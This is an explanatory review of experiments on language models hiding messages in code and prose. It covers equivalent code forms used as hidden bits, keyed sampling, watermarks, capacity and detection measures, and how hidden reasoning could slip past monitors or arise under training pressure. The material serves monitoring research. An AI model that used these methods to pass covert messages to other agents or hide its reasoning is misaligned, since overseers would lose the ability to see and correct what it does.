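# Experiments on language models hiding information in code and formal outputs

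## What it means to hide a message in code

Steganography is hiding a message so that an observer does not notice there is one. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Ross Anderson retells an early example, in which the Greeks learned of Xerxes' intentions from a message under the wax of a writing tablet. Modern versions have often used images, sound and video, where a small change to the data is hard to see or hear. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can also be used this way. One model writes an ordinary-looking text with a message hidden in it, and a second model extracts the message.

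Much of the experimental work on how language models hide information uses prose, but models also write a large amount of computer code. Code can hide a message because a programmer constantly makes small choices that don't affect what the program does, and an author can send a message by making those choices according to a plan. Experiments can test whether language models are able to do this and whether anyone inspecting the program would notice.

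### The prisoners' problem

Hiding a message is usually described in terms of the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons formulated in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter. If he sees anything in cipher, he puts them in solitary confinement. Encryption alone therefore doesn't help them, so they need to hide the plan in letters that read like ordinary ones.

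Simmons's real application was arms control. By Anderson's account, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each side had to work out whether the other's equipment could smuggle forbidden information past its monitoring. Someone who reviews a language model's output has much the same problem, because output that looks fine might also carry hidden information.

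In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) restate the problem for language models, with a Sender, a Receiver and an Auditor who replaces the warden. When the output is code, the sender is a model that writes a program, and the receiver is a model that later reads it. The auditor, or monitor, is the person or model that inspects the program in between. The hidden message is called the payload and is measured in bits. The ordinary-looking program that carries it is called the cover.

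The monitor's job is harder here than it was for much of the field's history. Older methods for text altered an existing document, so an original existed somewhere. A language model usually writes the whole cover from scratch, as Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, so the monitor has no original to compare it with. It is also hard to collect a sample of innocent outputs for comparison. Anwar and colleagues call this circular for models' written-out reasoning, because whoever collects the sample must already know which outputs are innocent.

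### One bit in a comparison

Here are two versions of a short function in the programming language Python.

```python
def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18
```

```python
def is_adult(age):
    return 18 <= age
```

Both functions return "true" for any age of 18 or more and "false" for any lower number, so no one can tell them apart by calling them with a number and checking the answer. Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed beforehand that the first form means 0 and the second means 1. The sender can then transmit one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, by choosing which form to write. The receiver can read the bit by looking at the code, without running it.

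A real program has many places where the writer can choose between equivalent forms. Ten independent two-way choices give 1,024 combinations and so carry ten bits, and a single four-way choice carries two. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, list eight pairs of interchangeable forms in Python, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, or an if/else block and a one-line conditional. They also use the style of variable names, where a choice among four conventions (`num_val`, `NumVal` and so on) gives two bits per variable.

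Hiding data in code is older than language models. *Hydan*, by El-Khalil and Keromytis, hid data in executable files by swapping machine instructions for others that give the same result, such as adding 50 to a number or subtracting −50 from it. The two instructions can set some of the processor's internal flags differently, so Hydan doesn't make a swap if a later instruction depends on a flag that would change. Python requires similar care, because `a + b` equals `b + a` when both are numbers, but generally not when they are pieces of text.

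Two forms that behave alike can still look different to a reader. Most programmers would write `age >= 18`, and a file full of comparisons like `18 <= age` would look odd to some reviewers. El-Khalil and Keromytis found the same problem in machine code. For many of their sets of equivalent instructions, ordinary software almost always used one form, which made their hidden messages easy to detect, especially long ones.

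The rule "first form 0, second form 1" is an agreed scheme, meaning an encoding method that sender and receiver fix in advance. A monitor who knows the rule can read the payload as easily as the receiver can. To prevent this, sender and receiver can add a key, which is secret information that they share and the monitor lacks. The key might determine which places in the program carry bits and in what order to read them. Choi and colleagues use a key this way, and assume that the adversary knows their whole method but cannot work out which place in the code stands for which bit. Following the custom in cryptography, Anderson makes the same assumption about the warden, so that security rests on the key alone. An agreed scheme without a key can get past a monitor only if the monitor does not know the scheme or does not think to look for it.

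### Encryption, watermarks, backdoors and open ciphers

Encryption protects what a message says but doesn't hide that the message exists. If a configuration file has a field full of encrypted data, any reviewer can see that something is there and can ask about it or delete it. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) compares cryptography to using lockers and steganography to using inconspicuous hiding spots. The two techniques can be combined, as in Hydan, which encrypts the payload and then hides the result.

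Watermarking is harder to separate from steganography because the two can use identical techniques. A watermark is meant to show where an output came from. The system that Choi and colleagues built writes a 24-bit identifier, such as "gpt4", into a Python program by renaming variables and turning comparisons around, as in the `is_adult` example. Its aim is different from steganography's, though. A company can announce that it watermarks all its model's code, and the watermark still works as long as users cannot remove it, whereas a steganographic message has failed once the monitor suspects it is there. Research on code watermarks is therefore good evidence about how many bits a program can hold and how well they survive editing, but weaker evidence about whether a monitor would notice them, since avoiding notice is not the designers' main goal.

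A backdoor is hidden behaviour, such as a login routine that lets in anyone who types one particular string. The program does something that its description leaves out, and a tester who happened to type that string would find it. "Easter eggs" are the harmless version, such as the animations El-Khalil and Keromytis mention that appear only after a secret sequence of keystrokes. By contrast, `is_adult` does what it appears to do on every number, and its payload can be read only in the source.

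A model can also reason in an open cipher. Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers use those steps to check what a model is doing. A model could write the steps in Base64, a standard way of representing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A person can see that the string is there but cannot read it at a glance. Other models can read it with little trouble. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models prose texts that contained plain Base64 strings, and each model recovered the message from at least 86 of 87 texts.

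In hidden reasoning, by contrast, a model writes intermediate steps inside text that appears to be about something else, then uses them later in its output. The same model is both sender and receiver. In practice, the two cases are not always easy to distinguish. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of strangely worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and cannot say whether it is a harmless quirk or an attempt at encoding.

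### What changes when the cover has to run

Code leaves less room for a hidden message than prose does, because a reader can get past a clumsy synonym but a missing bracket may break a program. Choi and colleagues write that a watermark in code has to preserve both validity (the program still compiles) and behaviour (it still gives the same output), and that a single misplaced token can break either. The same is true of any hidden message. The tool Hydan could store about one bit in every 110 bits of machine code, while a comparable tool for images managed one in 17.

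Programs use structured files, such as JSON files, to exchange data. A missing comma makes a JSON file unreadable, but the format attaches no meaning to indentation or to the order of the named fields in an object, so a sender could hide a message in either. Program source also contains text that the machine ignores, such as comments. Comments are written in prose, so a sender can word them as freely as any other prose.

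Strictness also helps the monitor. A reviewer can run a program's tests before and after a change and compare the results, whereas checking that a paraphrased paragraph has kept its meaning takes some judgement. Passing tests show only that the two versions agree on the inputs tested. Machine-checked proofs, in which software verifies every logical step, are stricter still.

A monitor can alter messages as well as read them. Anderson distinguishes passive wardens, who only watch the messages, from active ones, who try to remove anything hidden in them. Postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. One of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" With code, the active warden's work is partly automatic, because programmers already use tools that lay out a file by fixed rules. Researchers call this kind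 of rewriting normalisation. It makes equivalent versions of a file identical or nearly identical, and so erases any bits encoded in the differences it removes. Payloads hidden in spacing or invisible characters are especially vulnerable. Yan and colleagues note that, in text generally, even copying and pasting can destroy them.

How much disappears depends on how deep the rewriting goes. Choi and colleagues sort the possible changes by depth.

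| Kind of change | Example | Effect on their watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting | White space, comments, blank lines | None |
| Syntactic | Renaming variables | Up to two bits lost per renamed variable |
| Structural | Turning every comparison around | Corrupts every place of that type |
| Algorithmic | Another model writes the program again | Replaces all the original choices |

A tool that only tidies white space would leave both versions of `is_adult` unchanged. But developers make deeper changes even when no monitor requires them. *SynMark* (2026), a paper on another code watermark, starts from the observation that developers commonly rename, reformat and restructure model-written code when they reuse it in other projects.

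### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Experimenters have three main ways to get a model to hide something. The simplest is prompting, which means putting the request in the model's input. Tailor and colleagues, for example, gave a model an everyday task, a private message and an encoding rule, then gave a decoder the resulting text and the same rule. Their 7,200 texts were all prose. Success in such an experiment shows that a model can hide a message when asked and given an encoding rule, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would do so unasked.

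Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a fairly small set of examples of the desired behaviour. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on 2,000 demonstrations, again in prose. The opening sentence of each answer, taken from a list, looked like padding but stood for an intermediate result the model needed later. The fine-tuned model outscored one that had learned to answer directly. A model that opened with sentences chosen at random from the same list gained nothing, so the benefit came from the information in the sentence and not from the extra words. However, the model failed to learn to use the scheme accurately in two of the six training runs. The researchers had also designed the scheme themselves, so the experiment doesn't show a model inventing one.

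In reinforcement learning, nobody has to give the model a scheme for hiding information. A program, a person or another model scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Roger and Greenblatt explain how this could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Training usually rewards correct answers, but it may also penalise some of the steps that lead to them, perhaps because they make the answer too long or because users dislike them. A model that disguised those steps instead of dropping them would get the reward and avoid the penalty. This is an example of training pressure, a reward or penalty that favours hiding information, whether or not anyone intended it to. Experiments with reinforcement learning are the most informative of the three about whether hiding could arise by accident, provided the experimenters did not give the model its scheme.

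### Why anyone tests for this

Code increasingly passes from one model to another. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes current systems as able to write and run code and to collaborate with other agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with some independence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to use a language model to monitor an agent's actions and outputs.

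Suppose one agent writes a module, a test suite checks its behavior, a monitor reads its code, and a second agent builds on it. A payload like the one in `is_adult` doesn't change the module's behavior, so the module can pass every test and still carry a message to the second agent that the reviewers did not see. Only the monitor could catch the message, and to do so it would have to notice a pattern in choices that each look legitimate on their own.

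Anwar and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model's written reasoning contains encoded hints for passing some difficult unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program). An agent that can decode the hints passes the tests far more often than an equally able agent that cannot, although both have read the same text.

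## How to measure a hidden message

If a sender can choose among N versions of a program that all work and look ordinary, the choice can convey at most log₂ N bits. For example, 8 versions can convey at most 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. No encoding can exceed this limit, because the receiver learns only which version the sender chose.

### Counting the versions of one program

A sender might have three kinds of choice in a Python program of about 60 lines. Its six functions can go in any order. Each of its eight variables has four plausible names. In five places, the sender can choose between two equivalent constructs, such as `age >= 18` and `18 <= age`.

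| Choice | Number of versions | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of six functions | 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 | 9.5 |
| Eight names, four options each | 4⁸ = 65,536 | 16 |
| Five pairs of constructs | 2⁵ = 32 | 5 |
| All together | about 1.5 billion | 30.5 |

The choices are independent, so the numbers of versions multiply and the bits add. A letter takes about 4.7 bits, so the program has room for only a six-letter word. But if two models share a list, 30 bits could identify any one of a billion entries on it, and a single bit could signal to a reviewing model whether to approve a change.

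A simple encoder would get slightly less than 30.5 bits because it can use only 512 of the 720 orders, which encode 9 whole bits. El-Khalil and Keromytis round down in the same way in their formula for hiding data in the order of a program's functions.

The names are a bigger problem. Most programmers keep to one naming style throughout a file. If the four options for each variable were four such styles, a program that mixed them would look strange. A sender who kept to one style would have only four versions to choose from, so the names would carry 2 bits instead of 16. Even so, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) mentions variable names as a channel that deserves particular scrutiny from monitors, although its experiments were all on prose.

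### What unusual choices cost

The formula assumes that every version is equally usable, and in real code that is rarely true. Suppose programmers write `age >= 18` in 95 cases out of 100 and `18 <= age` in the other 5. A sender who used each form half the time would get a full bit from every comparison, but a monitor with enough code to look at could simply count them. To match the usual frequencies, the sender has to use the odd form only one time in 20. A choice that predictable carries much less information:

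0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

Five such pairs would carry 1.4 bits instead of 5. The sender might be able to hide more than that in one short program, because five comparisons are too few to infer much from, but the pattern would show over a large code base.

Researchers measured this effect in software long before language models could write code. El-Khalil and Keromytis's 2004 tool, Hydan, hides messages in compiled programs by swapping equivalent instructions. By their figures, it can hide 11,766 bits in a 210 KB program, of which about 158 KB is actual code. However, 592 programs from the operating system OpenBSD always used the same one of four equivalent instructions to set a register to zero, so a single use of another would stand out.

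El-Khalil and Keromytis therefore also calculated how much Hydan could hide if it kept each instruction as common as it normally is.

| Operating system | Code needed per hidden bit, ignoring frequencies | Code needed per hidden bit, keeping normal frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBSD | 106 bits | 66.0 KB |
| FreeBSD | 104 bits | 61.2 KB |
| NetBSD | 95 bits | 9.81 KB |
| Windows XP | 137 bits | 1.24 KB |

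At these rates, 158 KB of code would hold about 127 bits on Windows XP, enough for a cryptographic key, but only 2 bits on OpenBSD. The gap comes mostly from the systems' compilers, so a capacity measured on one body of code may not apply to another. The same should be true of source code written by different language models, since each model presumably writes code differently.

Other kinds of choice, such as the order of functions, have less of this problem. Function order depends mainly on the source code, which differs from program to program, so there is no normal order to compare it with, except in well-known libraries. The programs that El-Khalil and Keromytis examined had 315 functions on average, enough for about 2,165 bits by the formula. Adding function order would have improved Hydan's rate from one bit in 110 to one in 80, and they estimated that also reordering several internal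 tables would bring it to one in 36. Mahoney, Franco and colleagues report in *Leave It to Weaver* that a later tool for compiled programs averaged one in 88.

### Recovery against chance

Capacity is an upper limit on how much a sender could hide. Measuring what a model actually does takes four scores: how often the receiver reads the payload, whether the cover still works, how often a monitor detects the message, and how many bits each unit of output carries. A sender can easily do well on any one of these alone. For example, pasting the payload into a comment gives perfect recovery and a working program, while omitting the payload leaves a monitor nothing to detect.

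A recovery rate means little unless we know how often a guess would succeed. If the payload is one of n equally likely values, the chance rate is 1/n. In the tests by Schulz and colleagues, it was 50% for payloads with two possible values and 20% for those with five.

Sometimes the chance rate is harder to work out. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 28 models to answer an everyday question in prose while hiding a sequence of digits in the initial letters. Each digit had its own letter, and ordinary English would produce the right letter about 6% of the time, so the chance of getting four digits in a row was roughly 1 in 100,000.

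The measured success rate also depends on whether partial answers count. With four digits to hide, Claude Opus 4.5 encoded 92% of the digits correctly on average, but got the whole sequence right in only 54% of trials. With 16 digits, the two rates were 29% and 0%. Either measure can be appropriate, depending on the message. One wrong character makes a password useless, but a receiver may well be able to act on most of a sentence.

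A flexible scoring method might also find a phrase by chance when nobody hid one. Tailor and colleagues wrote a program that searched prose texts for the hidden phrase in several possible patterns and alignments. To check for false matches, they searched each of 1,500 texts for a phrase that belonged to a different text. The six patterns they had added after looking at the data produced no matches.

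A recovery rate depends on both how well the sender hides the phrase and how well the receiver finds it. That search program also helped separate the two by finding 168 texts in which the phrase was present but the receiver had missed it. When different receivers were given the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. A test with only Claude as the receiver would have made Gemini look almost unable to hide anything.

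Checking the text directly is better, but a checker finds only the patterns its designers thought of. With the original set of patterns, Tailor and colleagues verified a hidden phrase in 42.8% of Gemini's texts, the lowest share of the three models. With the six added patterns, they verified one in 71.0% of the same texts, the highest share. Even with these patterns, the checker could not find 946 phrases that receivers had correctly named.

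### From a recovery rate to bits

Suppose the sender hides one of 16 equally likely messages, and the receiver names the right one 60% of the time. The channel then carries about 1.5 bits per message. It would carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits if the receiver were always right.

Before the receiver reads the program, there are 16 possibilities, or 4 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards, the message that the receiver names has a 60% chance of being the right one. If errors are spread evenly, the other 15 messages share the remaining 40%, or about 2.7% each. The uncertainty that is left is:

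0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(15/0.4) ≈ 2.5 bits

The program has therefore conveyed about 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 bits. At 90% recovery, it would have conveyed about 3.1 bits. At 25%, four times the chance rate, it would have conveyed only about 0.3 bits.

The assumption about errors matters a lot. Suppose the receiver only ever confused each message with one particular neighbour. The recovery rate would still be 60%, but the program would convey about 3 bits, because each answer would leave only two possible messages. So a test should report which wrong answers the receiver gave and how often, as well as the share of right ones.

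Averages over several positions can mislead in the same way. In one experiment by Schulz and colleagues, again on prose, a model had to encode five yes-or-no values and got 69% of them right. It got the first value right but was close to guessing from the third onwards. An average of 70% could mean that the first two values are always right and the other three are pure guesses, in which case the text conveys 2 bits. It could also mean that each value is right 70% of the time, in which case the text conveys only about 0.6 bits.

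### The cover, the monitor and the rate

When the cover is code, the experimenter can check it fairly easily by running the tests on programs that carry a payload and on programs that the same model wrote for the same tasks without one. If 90% of the ordinary programs pass and 70% of those with a payload do, hiding the message has lowered the pass rate by 20 percentage points. A payload in a program that fails its tests should count as a failure, even if the receiver can read it.

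Prose experiments are often less strict about this score. Karpov used four scorers, which measured the accuracy of the hidden answer, the quality of the encoding, whether the model evaded a monitor, and whether it attempted the task at all. None of them graded the visible answer directly, though a bad one might have made the monitor suspicious. In some of their tests, Schulz and colleagues asked for only one or two opening sentences, so the model had little visible work to get right. Hiding a message in a program that must pass a demanding test suite would be harder.

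Testing a detector requires clean files as controls, because a detector that flags everything catches every message. Blasco, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues ran such a test on compiled programs in *Steganalysis of Hydan* (2009). They recorded how often each instruction in groups of equivalents appeared in 1,261 ordinary Ubuntu programs. They excluded the groups whose frequencies varied from program to program, and scored each program by how far its frequencies in the remaining groups differed from normal. The final test used 1,063 clean programs and two altered copies of each, one with a Hydan message filling 40% of the available space and one with a message filling 80%. The detector classified all 3,189 files correctly.

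The detector's success is striking because Hydan's output does the same thing as the original program and has the same size. Hydan's secret key didn't prevent detection, since the detector only needed to count instructions. However, all the files came from one operating system, and even the shorter messages were long relative to the space available. A short payload, or a program from an unfamiliar compiler, might have been harder to classify. The detector raised no false alarms on 1,063 clean files, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%.

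When the sender is a language model, the best controls are texts or programs that the same model wrote for the same tasks with no message to hide. Otherwise the monitor may just be detecting the model's style. Tailor and colleagues used controls of this kind for prose. Their monitor gave each text a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and they calculated the AUC, which is how often a text with a message scored higher than a clean one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the text with a message always scored higher. For two patterns that they found in Gemini's texts under the same encoding rule, the AUC was 0.98 and 0.72. The two groups of texts also answered different mixes of questions, so the pattern may not explain the whole difference.

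An AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold, but anyone running a monitor has to pick one. A developer who can tolerate false alarms on one clean program in 100 needs to know what share of hidden messages the monitor catches at that rate, which the AUC doesn't show. Schulz and colleagues set a threshold by treating any text that scored 3 or less out of 10 as unsuspicious. They checked that ordinary text scored within that limit and that conspicuous insertions scored above it. For cases where clean controls can't be obtained, Anwar and colleagues propose the steganographic gap, which compares how useful a text is to the receiver and to the monitor.

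The last score is the hidden channel's rate, which *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) defines as the logarithm of the number of possible messages divided by the length of the signal. The example program has room for 30.5 bits in 60 lines, or about half a bit per line. If it carried one of 16 messages and a decoder recovered it 60% of the time, the rate would be 1.5 bits in 60 lines, or one bit per 40 lines.

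Lines of code are easy to count but hard to compare, because some lines leave the writer no choice. Researchers who work on generated text often count tokens instead, the words or word fragments in which a language model writes. They may also divide the number of hidden bits by how unpredictable the tokens were. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes the usual definition of capacity as the number of bits that a sender can embed and a receiver correctly extract per token, relative to the information in that token. If a token was as unpredictable as a choice among four equally likely options, it held 2 bits, and a method that hid 1 bit in it would score 50%. Yan and colleagues find that this kind of measure is becoming more common because it allows fair comparisons between models. It would suit code well, because a model writing code often has only one sensible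 way to continue.

### Design choices that change the result

The source of the payload strongly affects the results, so two experimenters could test the same model, report all four scores and still reach opposite conclusions. Tailor and colleagues used short English phrases from a list with 412 distinct entries. A phrase such as "serene lakes" takes up 96 bits at 8 bits per character, but picking one entry from that list conveys at most 8.7 bits. Even without the list, a receiver can use its knowledge of English to repair a damaged phrase.

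Recovery scores can overstate how accurately a model reads a hidden phrase. In one test, researchers edited 58 texts so that the hidden phrase changed by one character. Gemini 3.5 Flash reported the new phrase 4 times and the original 44 times. For example, when "media molds us" became "meeia molds us", it still answered "media molds us". An ordinary recovery score would have counted all 44 as successes. Gemini did use the text, because it followed 48 of 49 edits that replaced the whole phrase. It seems to have read most of the letters and corrected the rest to make a sensible phrase. Random strings of bits avoid this problem because a model can't guess one bit from the others.

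Letting the sender choose its own payload is even riskier, because two copies of one model may well pick the same word when asked for a random one. The receiver could then name the right word even if the program didn't encode it. Also giving the receiver some programs with no hidden message would show how often that happens.

The opposite error is to test only whether a model can hide a message that it also has to work out. Schulz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to encode values given in its prompt, and it was nearly perfect within about 100 training steps. When it had to calculate the values as it wrote, its accuracy was still only 69% after 760 steps, against a chance rate of 50%. Karpov gave models hidden arithmetic and school maths problems, and in 83 trials none both solved the problem and encoded the solution. Someone who ran only tests that require the model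 to compute the message could easily underestimate how well it can pass on a message it already has.

What the receiver knows can matter just as much. Although Tailor and colleagues gave every receiver the encoding rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 read only 5 of 72 texts by Gemini. It read 57 when it was also told which features of the text to extract and where to look. The same instructions raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 16 to 30, although it failed on 8 phrases that it had read without them. GPT-5.4-mini decoded all 72 when the researchers extracted the symbols for it, so its difficulty was in finding the symbols.

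Giving the receiver detailed instructions helps diagnose a failure like this one, but it can exaggerate the danger. The researchers had used the known phrase to find where it began and ended in the text, and a real receiver wouldn't have that information. At the other extreme, we learn very little about the sender when a receiver with no reason to look for a message fails to find one. It makes sense to run the test with several levels of help and report each result separately.

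Experimenters also need to choose carefully what the monitor knows. Tailor and colleagues' monitor saw the visible task and the text, but not the encoding rule. Schulz and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to look for anything that didn't serve the visible task, and Karpov used a copy of the sender. Blasco and colleagues, by contrast, knew how Hydan worked, though not the key, and caught every message. Testing with one monitor that knows nothing about the encoding and another that knows everything except the key gives a much better idea of how well a message is hidden.

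A monitor also has an unfair advantage if it is given the original program alongside the altered one, because it can find every difference. In practice, there is usually no original. The test set-up may also expose the sender. In the tests by Schulz and colleagues, each answer ended with a line that stated the hidden result. They removed that line before giving the text to the monitor, which could otherwise have flagged it without detecting the encoding.

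Finally, many models can reason privately before they write anything that a receiver or monitor will see. Tailor and colleagues allowed this and passed on only the finished text. A sender that reasons privately can draft a text, check its encoding and fix mistakes, so it will probably look more capable than the same model without private reasoning. Allowing it is a fair way to test a model that people use with reasoning switched on, but the result isn't comparable with that of a model that had to answer without reasoning first.

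A test of hidden reasoning doesn't work if the model has private working space, because the model could solve the problem there and then copy the steps into the cover. This would look the same as reasoning through the cover. Schulz and colleagues therefore switched private reasoning off, and Karpov did so for the models where this was possible. But models can still do some calculation without writing anything down, so the experimenter also needs to know how often the model gets the answer with no written steps.

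In one prose task from Schulz and colleagues, where the visible answer listed ways of packing items, GPT-5.5 found the hidden result 92% of the time. Without written steps it scored 46%, about the same as guessing, so the hidden steps evidently helped. On some of their other yes-or-no tasks, models were nearly always right without writing any steps. A high score on those tasks would not have been evidence of hidden reasoning, so the researchers used a harder problem with five states instead.

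Refusals complicate all of these comparisons. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their prompting tests because they often refused. In Karpov's counting task, GPT-4.1 did better than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. A low score may therefore reflect a model's safety training rather than its ability, so a test should report refusals separately from failed attempts. Classifying refusals takes some care, because in 6 of 644 trials GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything and then partly did it anyway.

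## Tests in which sender and receiver share a key or a scheme

People use "a language model hiding a message" to describe two different kinds of experiment. In one, separate software chooses the words, and the model only supplies the probabilities. In the other, the model receives a message and an encoding rule and must itself write the text that hides the message.

Experiments in which outside software does the encoding show how much a text or program can hold and how hard a message can be to detect. They provide almost no evidence about what a model could do unaided, and the model used may be too weak to follow an instruction to hide something. Whether two models could pass hidden messages without human help has to be tested with the model doing the encoding. So far, models have encoded messages much less well than software has.

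### Choosing words with a key

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keyed sampling makes the pick depend on the hidden message instead.

The sender encrypts the message with the key, which turns it into a string of bits that looks random. The software uses those bits in place of a random number generator to choose each token. The receiver runs the same model over the finished text, works out which bits led to each token, and decrypts them. A monitor without the key sees what looks like an ordinary random choice at every step.

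The difficulty is that some tokens are much more likely than others. Suppose again that a model writes `age >= 18` in 95 cases out of 100 and `18 <= age` in the other 5. The sender can link the rare form to one in 20 possible messages and the usual form to the rest. Encrypted messages are spread evenly over the possibilities, so the rare form still appears one time in 20. A receiver who sees it can rule out 19 of every 20 messages, which gives 4.3 bits. The usual form rules out only one in 20, which gives 0.07 bits. The receiver can keep ruling out messages with each further choice until only one is left. The average is 0.29 bits per comparison, as before, which is the most that such a predictable choice can carry.

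In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved that a method of hiding messages is perfectly secure if and only if it uses a coupling, which is a way of pairing messages with outputs that leaves the usual frequencies of both unchanged. They also proved that the method carries the most information when the coupling has the lowest possible entropy, meaning that it leaves as little as possible to chance. Finding the best coupling is computationally hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum entropy.

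"Perfectly secure" has an exact meaning here, which comes from a 1998 paper by Christian Cachin. Let C(x) be the probability that the model produces output x in ordinary use, and S(x) the probability that it does so when there is a message. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

D(C, S) = Σ C(x) × log₂(C(x)/S(x))

If a careless sender used each form of the comparison half the time, the divergence would be about 0.71 bits per comparison, and a monitor would need only a modest number of comparisons to detect the hidden message. A method is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. The outputs then have the same distribution with and without a message, so neither a statistical test nor a human reader can do better than guessing, however much text there is.

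The guarantee is strong, but it depends on two assumptions that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues themselves call unrealistic in some settings. The first is that everyone knows the exact distribution of ordinary outputs. In practice, the output matches what one model would write, which doesn't help much if the monitor expects code from a human programmer or a different model. The second is that the monitor reads the text without altering it. The text has to reach the receiver unchanged, and programmers often edit code.

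The experiments hid random 80-bit messages in the output of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), a speech model and an image model. None of the covers was code. The measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while that of three earlier methods was generally many orders of magnitude larger. Fewer than one bit in a million was recovered incorrectly.

Speed was more of a problem. The software handles the message in blocks, and larger blocks pack in more information but take longer to process. With 10-bit blocks, the extra work took about a tenth as long as running the model, and with 20-bit blocks it took about ten times as long. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the amount of computation also rises with the size of the vocabulary, and describes the method as hard to use in practice with a full vocabulary. This is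 an engineering limit that faster methods could remove.

### One text inside another of equal length

Norelli and Bronstein's *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* gives up the formal guarantee to gain capacity. Their software turns a meaningful text into a different text with the same number of tokens, on a subject the sender chooses. They hid the same passage attacking Julius Caesar in a recipe for roast boar and in a speech praising him. A secret prompt sets the subject of the cover text and serves as the key. An open model with 8 billion parameters was enough, and a laptop could encode or decode a paragraph in seconds.

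This is possible because meaningful text is fairly predictable. Roughly, the software records how unlikely each token of the secret text is under the model, then picks an equally unlikely token at the same position in the cover. If the secret text has few unlikely tokens, so does the cover. When the researchers tried to hide a random-looking string of letters and digits, the cover was gibberish. The "same length" result therefore applies to ordinary writing, not to passwords or encrypted data.

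To test how natural the covers looked, Norelli and Bronstein took 1,000 Reddit posts, cut each to 85 tokens, and calculated the probability that Llama 3 assigned to each. They then hid three of the posts, each in 100 covers. Every cover's probability fell within the range of the real posts, but on average the covers were less probable than the posts hidden in them. The same gap appeared with a different model, Phi-3.

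Someone who has both the original and the cover can usually tell them apart by checking which one a language model assigns a higher probability. A monitor normally has only the cover, and a somewhat improbable Reddit post isn't suspicious. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how often a real monitor would catch these covers or wrongly flag innocent posts.

### Why code has less room

The gap in probability arises because the software of Norelli and Bronstein often passes over the only sensible next word, which matters a great deal for code. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%. But the software picks the model's most probable token only when the secret text requires it, which was the case for only about 40% of tokens in a magazine article they analysed. The cover text will therefore often have another word where a reader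 expects "Caesar".

When hiding information makes a model choose the wrong token, the result is an odd sentence in prose but usually an error in a program. *CodeIP* (Guan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a watermarked model writes a colon where Python needs the keyword `in`. If a program had ten places like this and the software got each one right 40% of the time, only about one program in 10,000 would have all ten right.

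Keyed sampling doesn't cause such errors, because it keeps every token as likely as it was before. However, it can hide almost nothing in a forced token. A token with a probability of 99.9% carries at most about 0.01 bits. A passage of 100 tokens would carry 100 bits if every token were an even choice between two options, but only about 11 bits if 90 of them had a probability of 99.9%.

*Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about editing existing code. Prose has many small words, such as articles and prepositions, that a writer can change without anyone noticing, but almost every token in code affects what the program does or how a reader understands it. Even renaming a variable means changing it everywhere it appears.

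Yang and colleagues also adapted AWT, a watermark for prose, to code. An automatic detector scored 0.90 on the marked code, where 1 is perfect, while AWT's designers had reported a score of only 0.53 on prose. This gap probably overstates how much easier the watermark is to detect in code than in prose. Fewer than 1% of the functions that AWT had marked were still valid code, so the detector may have learned to spot broken syntax.

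### Watermarks that carry several bits

The best figures for real programs come from watermarks that are long enough to hold an identifier. In these, too, software does the hiding.

Yang and colleagues' SrcMarker hides a four-bit message in an existing function by rewriting it. One neural network picks a new variable name and a set of equivalent constructs, such as a `for` loop in place of a `while` loop. Ordinary software makes these changes according to fixed rules so that the code keeps working, and a second network decodes the message.

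The rules allow up to 4,096 combinations of constructs, but a function without loops can't use the rules for loops. The average function in the researchers' main Java collection had only about 18 possible versions, which can encode at most 4.2 bits, even if every version looked equally natural.

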